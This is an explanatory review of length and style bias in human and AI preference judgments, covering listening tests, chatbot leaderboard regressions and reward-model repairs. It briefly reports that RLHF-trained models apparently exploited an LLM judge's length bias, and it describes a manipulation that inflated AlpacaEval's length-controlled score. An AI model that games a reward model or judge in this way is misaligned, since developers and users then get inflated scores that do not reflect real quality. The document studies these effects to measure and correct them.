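In *Automatic Audio Equalization with Semantic Embeddings*, Moliner, Välimäki and colleagues (2025) had eight listeners compare differently equalised versions of four music excerpts. They matched the clips for loudness and presented each pair twice, in case listeners favoured the letter A or B when unsure. This gave 64 votes for each comparison between methods, but asking the same people to judge a pair twice doesn't provide twice as much independent evidence.

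In one comparison, a method won by 40 votes to 24. The researchers reported p = 0.005, but their test treated the wins and losses as two independent samples. A standard test of 40 wins in 64 votes gives a p-value of about 0.06. Even that overstates the evidence, because the votes came from only eight people and four excerpts.

### Ties

Without a tie option, annotators who see no difference in quality have to choose anyway, and they may pick the longer or louder item. Moliner and colleagues encouraged listeners to choose at random in such cases, but people may not be able to do that reliably.

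*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi et al., 2025) describes a website where people vote on AI-generated music and can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site encourages decisive votes by offering a download link for the preferred track, which might discourage some people from choosing a tie.

A tie option helps only if the developer keeps the ties. Suppose two answers are equally good, half of the annotators declare a tie, and the others choose the longer answer 60% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the longer answer's win rate is 55%. Discarding the ties raises it to 60%, which doubles the apparent advantage of length. SpeechJudge discarded ties before training, which reduced its data from 99,000 pairs to 79,000.

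### Instructions

Telling a judge to ignore length is easy, but it often doesn't work on LLM judges. In the speech audit, such an instruction barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference for richer wording. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, told LLM judges to assess only whether answers followed formatting rules and not to let length influence them. The judges were still biased toward wordy, assertive and flattering answers.

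The evidence on human annotators is less clear. The SpeechJudge guidelines told annotators not to let minor errors in individual words affect their judgment of naturalness, but intelligibility still influenced the votes enough that the researchers filtered the data. The annotators may have followed the instruction anyway, because the guidelines let them take large numbers of errors into account.

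It may work better to tell annotators how length should count, as OpenAI did with its length budget for book summaries. Instructions can also explain differences unrelated to quality. *VoiceStar* (2025) warned listeners that some clips came from the middle of longer recordings, and told them not to mark a clip down for missing sounds at the beginning or end.

### Catch pairs

Developers can check whether text annotators are paying attention by including catch pairs, such as a padded wrong answer and a short right one. Suppose a careful annotator chooses the right answer in 90% of catch pairs, while someone who mostly goes by length chooses it in 30%. With ten catch pairs and a pass mark of seven, the careful annotator passes about 99% of the time and the other about 1%.

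Catch pairs, in which one answer contains an obvious error, won't reveal a mild length bias. If the right answer's Bradley–Terry score is 3 log-odds higher, giving the wrong answer a length advantage of 0.4 lowers the right answer's chance of winning only from 95% to 93%.

A more sensitive test compares an answer with a padded copy of itself. If the two would otherwise be evenly matched, an advantage of 0.4 gives the padded copy 60% of the votes. Detecting this preference with 80% probability takes about 200 votes, which is too many for one annotator but practical for a panel. Both kinds of catch pair suit factual questions better than poetry, because they need either a clear right answer or text that is clearly padding.

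Developers can also screen annotators by how often they agree with one another, but this doesn't catch a shared bias. The SpeechJudge researchers trained their 69 annotators and removed the data of one who agreed with the others less than 30% of the time. This rule can identify someone who clicks at random, but if most annotators favour longer answers, it could also remove someone who doesn't. The ITU's rules for small defects avoid this problem by forbidding the exclusion of annotators for disagreeing with the rest. No one seems to have published a test of whether catch pairs reduce length bias in preference data.

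### Separate ratings for verbosity

Listening tests sometimes ask people to rate fullness, clarity and other qualities separately. Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets similarly give each text answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity here means the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for, which a word count alone can't capture.

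When developers combine these scores into a reward, they can give verbosity a negative weight. But the helpfulness score may already contain a length bias if an answer's length impressed the annotator. Developers can't determine from the ratings alone what weight would offset that bias without penalising useful detail.

Ratings of separate qualities don't always agree with the overall preference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found such conflicts in nearly 30% of samples from UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI ratings. They attribute the conflicts mainly to poor data quality rather than to real trade-offs between qualities. A developer who adds a verbosity rating should therefore check that annotators, or LLM judges, apply it consistently.

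### Letting the reader choose the length

A chatbot could let readers choose the length of answers, much as listeners set the volume. For example, it could offer each model's answer in three lengths and ask readers to compare the models at the length they prefer. This might help readers tell similar models apart, as setting the volume seemed to help Koehl and Paquier's listeners tell similar loudspeakers apart. Readers' choices would also show how much detail they want for each kind of request.

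The analogy is limited because a model might write an excellent short answer and a poor long one, so the result would depend on which version readers chose. Readers also can't tell what a short version leaves out unless they open the longer one.

### Comparing two items or scoring them one at a time

Judges can also score each item separately, which may reduce the influence of surface differences because the judge doesn't see the two items side by side. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with four open language models as judges. They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions. They then instructed another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts.

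The rewritten answer reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% when the judge scored the answers separately. The table also shows how often the judges treated answers as equal in another experiment, where the answers followed formatting rules equally well and differed only in style.

| Judge | Reversals, scored separately | Reversals, compared directly | Ties, scored separately | Ties, compared directly |
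|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Separate scores might look more robust only because a judge that gives most answers the same score has few preferences to reverse. To test whether the scores could still detect real differences, the researchers paired an answer that followed three formatting rules with one that broke at least one of them. Both methods usually identified the better answer. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced accuracy in direct comparisons, especially when that answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed accuracy with separate scores.

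The 35% figure may still overstate the effect of style. The researchers always rewrote the losing answer, and they don't report how often a neutral rewrite would have reversed the verdict. Some reversals could therefore be due to random variation or accidental improvements.

Two other studies of LLM judges support this. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) concludes that pairwise comparison amplifies their biases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave pairs of answers average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively, on a ten-point scale. The models still picked winners in direct comparisons, but often picked a different winner when the comparison was repeated.

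Direct comparison can also make judgments more accurate. *MENLO* (2025), which evaluates how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, found that LLM judges predicted preferences up to 18 percentage points more accurately when they saw both answers than when they scored each one separately. Seeing both answers seems to make judges more sensitive to differences in general, including those that don't matter.

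For LLM judges, direct comparison is more easily swayed by irrelevant features than rating is. It is unclear whether the same is true of people, because Tripathi and colleagues tested no human raters. Earlier work they cite, by Bansal and colleagues, found that ratings and rankings led to inconsistent preferences for both people and AI models, but this doesn't show which method is more biased.

Separate scores have their own problems: people use rating scales differently, and scores can bunch together at the top. Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* uses pairwise votes because modern speech synthesisers have saturated the traditional 1-to-5 scale. Huo and colleagues recommend reporting both separate scores and pairwise results where possible.

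### Level and silence in speech and music data

Loudness can affect preference data for speech and music, and projects handle it differently. Artificial Analysis applies a single gain to each track in its music arena to bring it toward −16 LUFS, with no compression, limiting or equalisation. To prevent clipping, it doesn't boost a track so far that its peaks come within 1 dB of full scale.

That limit can leave dynamic tracks too quiet. Suppose a track measures −22 LUFS and its highest peak is 4 dB below full scale. It needs a 6 dB boost to reach the −16 LUFS target but has room for only 3 dB, so it plays at −19 LUFS, 3 dB quieter than a track that reaches the target. A heavily compressed track rarely has this problem. With a lower target, such as the −23 LUFS used by European broadcasters, far fewer tracks would need a boost.

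Other projects document fewer controls. Kim and colleagues describe how Music Arena generates and delivers its tracks but don't mention loudness matching. *SpeechJudge* required headphones, but its account of data collection mentions neither loudness matching nor trimming of silence. *VoiceStar* asked listeners to set a comfortable volume, which doesn't make two clips equally loud unless listeners readjust the volume between clips.

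SpeechJudge-GRM, one of the judges that preferred louder speech in the audit, was trained on the SpeechJudge votes. The votes may not have caused this preference, since the general-purpose Gemini models also preferred the louder clips.

Huo and colleagues advise evaluators to match loudness and trim silence at the beginning and end of clips, unless the test is meant to measure those properties. *SpeechCritic* (2026), for example, measures timing. Its annotators compare translated speech with an English original, choose an overall winner, and then judge five qualities separately, including whether pauses, duration and speaking rate match the original. Trimming the clips could remove some of the evidence they need.

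### Duration and response delay

Music Arena accepts tracks of different lengths but hides their duration from voters. This removes a visible cue, but a voter who plays both tracks to the end will still learn which is longer.

Some preference tests require listeners to play a minimum amount of each clip. Music Arena requires at least four seconds of each track, and Artificial Analysis requires ten. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena* asks for at least three seconds of each speech clip. *VoiceStar* required listeners to play each clip to the end, which is more practical for a sentence than for a song. With a short minimum, a vote on a three-minute track may depend mostly on its opening. Across 4,027 votes on pairs of music clips, *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) found a median listening time of 13.5 seconds per clip.

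Response delay is another surface property that could bias votes, since voters might favour the system that answers first. Music Arena waits until both tracks are ready and delivers them together. Kim and colleagues don't report how much a delay would affect the votes. They plan to list generation speed separately on the leaderboard, because some users care about it.

A similar control is possible for text. Many chatbots display an answer as they generate it, so a longer answer usually takes longer to finish. A developer could hide the answers until both are complete, but everyone would then have to wait for the slower model.

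### What studies should report

Readers can't judge these controls if a study doesn't describe them. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, October 2026) includes a checklist of what to report about listening tests: the playback device, the loudness normalisation, sample rate and duration of the excerpts, and whether the excerpts were cut from longer outputs. Researchers should use the same playback equipment and loudness procedure for every system. They should also say whether they standardised the audio format or compared each system's original output.

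Under the checklist, researchers should also hide the systems' names, randomise the order of items for each listener and counterbalance the order of systems. If a system was trained using a learned judge, they should report human votes on the same items alongside the judge's scores, because a higher score might show only that the system had learned to exploit the judge's biases.

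## Adjusting for length by regression after votes are collected

After people have voted on answers of unequal length, an analyst can no longer match the answers by length, but can still estimate how strongly length was associated with winning and subtract that amount. This method uses length as the surface term in the Bradley–Terry formula. Several public chatbot leaderboards rely on it.

### How the adjustment works

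1. For each vote, calculate how much longer one answer was than the other.
2. Scale the difference so that a typical one has a size of about 1.
3. Add the scaled difference, $z$, to the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplied by an unknown coefficient $\gamma$.
4. Use logistic regression to find the model scores and the value of $\gamma$ that best predict the votes.
5. Set $z$ to zero and calculate win rates from the scores alone.

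Suppose people cast 1,000 votes between models A and B. In every pair, one answer has 300 tokens and the other has 200. Let $z$ be the length of A's answer minus the length of B's, divided by 100, so $z = 1$ when A's answer is longer and $z = -1$ when B's is.

| | Votes | A's wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer longer | 800 | 528 | 66% |
| B's answer longer | 200 | 72 | 36% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

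If $\theta$ is the difference between the two models' scores, the best fit satisfies

$$\theta + \gamma = \ln\frac{528}{272} = 0.663, \qquad \theta - \gamma = \ln\frac{72}{128} = -0.575$$

This gives $\theta = 0.044$ and $\gamma = 0.619$. With $z = 0$, A's win rate is $\sigma(0.044)$, or 51%. Almost all of its lead came from pairs in which it wrote more.

The analyst is scoring models, and a model's answers vary in length, so these votes contain information about $\gamma$ that votes on items of fixed length lack. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls a property of an item a dynamic covariate if it changes between comparisons and a static covariate if it stays the same in every comparison.

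### The formulas behind two leaderboards

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Both the judge and the baseline were versions of GPT-4 Turbo when Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a correction for length. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, they fit

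$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

The first two terms are the models' scores. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_m$ is the length coefficient. The tanh function flattens large differences: a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, and a gap of two as only 0.96. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, $d_x$, which may affect the two models differently. The length-controlled win rate drops the length term and averages the rest over all the instructions:

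$$100 \times \frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\big)$$

Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, introduced a similar adjustment called style control in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The difference in each feature is

$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

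where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the amounts in the two answers. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 before normalisation, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. AlpacaEval treats both gaps as 20 tokens.

AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the published scores. Arena fits one coefficient per feature across all models and has no term for prompt difficulty.

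### What the first adjustments changed

Before AlpacaEval corrected for length, a model could raise its score just by writing longer answers. Dubois and colleagues prompted models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the win rates.

| Model and score | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
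| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from the request for detail after the correction. Some of that gain could be a real improvement in the answers, and some could be length bias that the formula did not remove.

The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so the correction brought the LLM judge closer to human votes that were not adjusted for length. This makes sense if the judge favoured length more than people did.

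Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally moved up in the rankings. One version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The largest losses were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Dubois and colleagues suggest that these models had exploited the judge's length bias.

In a regression on Chatbot Arena votes, LMSYS found coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. The length coefficient means that a length advantage of one standard deviation raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient then included part of the effect of length.

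ChatGPT-4o stayed first, but GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a language model's rating of each answer's tone to the regression. The length coefficient barely changed, at 0.238. Very positive answers had a small advantage (0.029) and neutral ones a small disadvantage (−0.026), while the emoji coefficient was close to zero (−0.004). With these controls, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7 rose.

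### Style control in 2026

Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its rankings for web development, images and video have no style-controlled version. LMArena had planned to add sentiment control to every category, but the public data include no separate sentiment-controlled ranking.

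The adjustment doesn't automatically transfer between tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default, because style affected votes differently there.

Arena has also extended the regression beyond style. In 2026, it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term for each bias. The position term is easier to justify than the length term, because being on the left can't make an answer better.

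Other leaderboards use similar methods. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare chatbots, applies style control by default. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent report in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) that turning style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th on the live leaderboard in July 2026.

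The coefficients also change when new votes are collected. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then asked people to compare the assistants. NVIDIA's own assistant, built from that base model, served as a reference. After the first round of votes, the agents received feedback and trained their models further for a second round.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
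|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Part of the variation is noise, since the two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes. The 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.036 to 0.370, so that round alone isn't enough to establish that length had an effect of its own once formatting was in the regression, even though the longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes.

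### Where the estimate can go wrong

The regression needs each model to write the longer answer in some of the pairs. If A's answer had been longer in all 1,000 invented pairs, we could estimate only the sum $\theta + \gamma = 0.405$, and any split between the two would fit the votes equally well. If B's answer had been longer in just 20 of the pairs, with the same win rates as before, the margin of error around A's adjusted 51% would grow from about 4 points to about 11.

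A leaderboard can fill this gap by estimating $\gamma$ from other models' votes, as Arena does. This requires assuming that extra words have the same effect on votes for every model, although one model may add useful analysis where another adds padding.

AlpacaEval's separate coefficients avoid that assumption but are easier to exploit. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge rejected the fragments, and the regression attributed the losses to their shortness. It then estimated the model's win rate at equal length from the few good answers that remained. The adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

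To limit this, the researchers penalise large length coefficients, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. The penalty reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted figure. A simpler correction averages two win rates, one from pairs where the model's answer is longer and one from pairs where it is shorter. This correction also gives 51% in the invented example, but it raised the win rate by 40.8 points under the same attack.

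The formula also has to account for how the effect of extra length varies with how long the answers are. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues split the votes by answer length. A length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. A single coefficient for the number of extra tokens would therefore correct too little when answers are short and too much when they are long. Arena's relative difference should handle this better, since it gives less weight to 100 extra tokens when both answers are long.

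Results also depend on which features the analyst includes. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. Adjusting for formatting alone moved OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b down 19 places. When they added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, it fell 48 places, and 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

Adding more features to the regression doesn't correct for unmeasured quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The regression has no measure of accuracy, so it attributes some of the benefit of accuracy to length. Tone has the same problem. One of LMArena's examples of a "very negative" answer bluntly tells a user that Egypt was never transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. The answer is correct, and a voter might choose it for that reason.

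### Removing merit along with bias

Suppose the voters in the invented example reward completeness rather than length, and the longer answer is usually more complete. They could cast the same 1,000 votes, and the regression would again reduce A's win rate to 51%, although 60% would be the right figure. If completeness accounted for half of $\gamma$, subtracting only the other half would leave A at about 56%. We can't tell from the regression which figure is right.

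This is over-adjustment, which means removing the effect of a mediator as if it were a confound. Dubois and colleagues explicitly treat length as an "undesirable mediator", one whose effect they don't want to count.

One way to look for over-adjustment is to compare the rankings with tests that don't rely on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues did this with seven capability benchmarks. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The correlation was 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for all the features. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though every confidence interval included zero. The results don't support the idea that adjustment brings a ranking of human votes closer to capability, but they also don't prove that it removed merit.

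Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval's LLM judge for length and measured the improvement by the judge's agreement with people, whereas Compar:IA's votes came from people. Correcting a judge that overvalues length can improve its agreement with people even if people's own preference for longer answers is mostly reasonable.

In *RSI Arena*, the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained had a median answer of 61 tokens in the first round, and its style-controlled rating was 207 points below that of NVIDIA's assistant. In the second round, its median answer was 508 tokens and the gap was 35 points. If the adjustment had removed the whole effect of length, writing more could not alone have raised the rating, so either the longer answers were better or the regression had undercorrected for very short ones.

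### What the adjusted score is for

Defenders of the method can reply that the adjusted score estimates something different, namely which model people would prefer if both wrote equally long answers. Dubois and colleagues present this as a simplifying assumption about what users want to compare. The comparison is reasonable because a user can ask a chatbot to write more or less, so a developer choosing between models may care how good each one's answers are at a given length. An adjusted ranking also gives companies less reason to make answers longer just to win votes.

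That reply works as long as readers don't treat the adjusted score as a measure of true quality or a forecast of what people will choose. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's assistant and the one that GPT-6 Astra had trained scored almost the same with style control, at 1,054 and 1,061 points. But in 65 direct comparisons held to settle the order, people chose NVIDIA's 39 times and the other 18 times. Some of these comparisons used web search, which the ratings exclude. A company that wants to know which assistant its customers will pick, style included, needs the unadjusted result.

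Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side and stating what the adjustment removes. The difference between a model's two positions shows how much its rank depends on presentation. The correct ranking may not lie between the two, because unmeasured differences can push the estimate of $\gamma$ too high or too low.

### Why loudness matching needs fewer assumptions

Regression predicts how people would have voted if the answers had been equally long. To do this, it needs an estimate of $\gamma$, a suitable formula and enough overlap in length. Loudness matching sets $z$ to zero before anyone votes, so it needs only a sufficiently accurate loudness measurement.

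Experiments could provide a stronger basis for the text adjustments. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such trials in 2026. Formatting is easier to test than length because a site can randomly show the same answer with or without its bold text and headers, and any consistent difference in the votes would come from the formatting. In a randomised trial of length, the measured effect would still include the value of any extra content.

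## Removing length from the reward model, and what can replace it

A leaderboard can subtract the effect of length after the votes are collected, but a reward model has to score new answers throughout training, so its developer has to change the scores themselves. The developer can subtract a penalty, recalibrate the scores, give length a separate output, change the training data or edit the network's internal computations. Any of these can weaken the link between length and reward, but showing that the repaired model measures quality better is much harder.

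### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest repair takes off a fixed amount for every character or token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $\alpha$ is the penalty per unit of length. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a penalty of 0.001 per character in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. Suppose an answer of 1,500 characters scores 2.4 and one of 1,000 characters scores 2.0. The penalty reduces the scores to 0.9 and 1.0, so the shorter answer now wins. The penalty per character is the same for every prompt, so 500 characters of useful legal analysis incur the same penalty as 500 characters of padding.

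Shinoda and colleagues also used reward models to pick the preferred answers in a dataset, then trained language models on those choices with DPO. With the reward model FsfairX and the policy Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the penalty shortened answers by about a fifth. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.8% to 44.0%, but the ordinary win rate fell from 49.7% to 46.9%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much of the judge's preference for the longer answers reflected better quality.

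Park and colleagues added a similar penalty to DPO itself. It also shortened answers, but Lamparth and colleagues report that in 11 of 12 settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward on the policy's own answers.

### Calibrating the scores after training

A fixed price assumes that every extra character has the same effect. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), instead estimates the effect from the reward model's own scores. It treats each score as true quality plus a bias that depends only on length:

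$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

1. Score a large set of answers with the finished reward model.
2. At each length, fit a line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight.
3. Take the fitted score at that length as the estimate of $b$.
4. Subtract it from the score of any answer of that length.

The calibration method doesn't require retraining the reward model, and it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models. But its estimate of length bias is right only if true quality doesn't vary with length. Otherwise the calibration removes real differences in quality along with the bias, as a regression on votes can.

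The curve also pools answers to different prompts, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose requests for essays get long answers with high scores, factual questions get short answers with lower scores, and length makes no difference within either group. The pooled curve would still slope upward, so subtracting it would make the reward model favour the shorter answer to every prompt.

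Lamparth and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they tested the calibration on five reward models, using 64 answers that a small Llama model generated for each AlpacaEval prompt. With answers to all prompts pooled, calibration cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher.

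The practical effect was small on AlpacaEval. When each reward model selected the highest-scoring of the 64 answers, the calibrated picks won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the uncalibrated ones. On school maths problems, calibration lowered the accuracy of one model's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used a single calibration setting throughout, so tuning it for each reward model might have given better results.

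### Separate heads for quality and length

ODIN, a 2024 method, separates length from quality during reward model training. The model has two final layers, called heads, which read the same internal representation. One head learns to score quality and the other length. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning, so the policy can't earn reward from it.

The two heads would learn much the same thing without a further constraint. Bu and colleagues, whose own method builds on ODIN, add this term to the training loss:

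$$|\rho(q, n)| - \rho(s, n)$$

Here $q$ is the quality head's score, $s$ is the length head's score, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimizing the term pushes the quality head's correlation with length toward zero and the length head's toward one. Another term keeps the two heads' weights from pointing in the same direction.

Like calibration, this constraint also removes credit from longer answers that really are better.

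In the original tests, ODIN policies scored better than ordinary ones at the same length. But in later tests, Kim and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for a policy trained with ODIN and 19.0% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. Their ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from (17.0%), so their reproduction of ODIN may have failed.

### The cost of ignoring length

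Bu and colleagues compared two-head separation with length balancing, which removes training pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. They trained the reward models on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows their own method.

| | No repair | Balanced data | Two heads | Prompt-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
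| Correlation of reward with length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Errors where people chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Errors where people chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |

Both existing repairs removed most of the correlation with length, but they also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive". They base the label on which answer people chose, not on the prompt, so it also covers pairs where the longer answer won because it was more accurate.

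Some increase in those errors was unavoidable. A reward model that ignored length and was right 60% of the time would be wrong on about 40% of each group, which is about twice 19.5%. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence of harm, but accuracy here means agreement with the votes. If length had swayed the voters, an unbiased model would agree with them less often.

### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

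Bu and colleagues keep the length head and add a third one, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,s(x,y)$$

Suppose a concise answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for length, and a detailed one scores 0.8 and 1.0. For a factual question with a length weight of $w = 0.1$, the concise answer wins 1.02 to 0.90. For a request to explain something to a beginner, $w$ might be 0.6, and the detailed answer wins 1.40 to 1.12.

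The model learns $w$ from the same votes as everything else, so if annotators reward padding whenever a question is open-ended, the model can learn to reward it too. It can still avoid applying one rule to every prompt.

GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the unrepaired reward model. The prompt-dependent version won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. The two-head version won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced version won 25% and lost 45%. GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers may explain part of the balanced policy's poor result, since its answers averaged only 125 tokens, compared with 261 for the unrepaired policy and 228 for the prompt-dependent one. Each result comes from a single training run.

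The prompt-dependent model was not consistently more accurate than an unrepaired reward model. In four further tests, on two other datasets and two other base models, it beat both existing repairs every time. It beat the unrepaired model only once, and was 0.3 to 1.7 points less accurate in the other three tests.

### Training on ties

Developers often throw ties away, but a tie between answers of different lengths is evidence that length alone shouldn't change the score. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting such ties and training on them.

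One analysis of why DPO learns irrelevant features uses a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. In this policy, a feature can gain weight because preferred answers have more of it on average, or because it correlates with a feature that matters. More data doesn't remove either cause.

Tie training works in two steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers that are equally good.
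2. Label one answer in each pair as the winner at random, and add the pairs to the training data.

If $d$ is the difference between the two answers' scores, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the score difference $d$ is 0, and rises to 0.81 when $d = 1$. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of quality and length. Quality is equal in a tie, so only length can make the scores differ, and training can reduce the loss only by shrinking the weight on length. A longer answer that is better because it is more complete isn't a tie, so the method should not reduce the credit for completeness.

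*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a test of the method on choices between hotels. In the training data for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, features that mattered, such as a hotel's rating, were correlated with irrelevant ones, such as its street number. Ordinary DPO did poorly once that correlation disappeared or reversed, and tie training did much better. In an experiment with a smaller neural network, the post reports that accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Near-ties also worked, so the two options in a pair don't have to be exactly equal.

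Street numbers are an easy case because everyone agrees they are irrelevant. With length, someone has to judge whether a long answer and a short one are equally good, and length can bias that judgment too. If annotators overrate long answers, the shorter answer will actually be better in some of the pairs they call ties.

Ties also cost money to collect, so *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) estimates how much each available tie would reduce reliance on irrelevant features and trains on the most useful ties.

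### Reweighting the pairs a developer already has

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, keep the existing preference data but change how much each pair counts. They sample many slightly different versions of a trained reward model. They give a training pair more weight if the versions that fit it well also do well on test pairs where style is misleading. They then train the reward model again with the new weights.

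The test pairs come from RM-Bench, which has a right and a wrong answer to each question, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy pairs the right answer has the richer style, in Normal pairs both answers have the same style, and in Hard pairs the wrong answer has the richer style.

Reweighting raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 14.2 points and lowered it on Easy pairs by 14.0. On Easy pairs that test whether a model answers harmless requests, accuracy fell by about 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced this drop to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Reweighting made those pairs count less, so the reward model learned less about when refusing is wrong. A second version, with separate targets for each subject area, gained less accuracy on Hard pairs and lost less on Easy ones.

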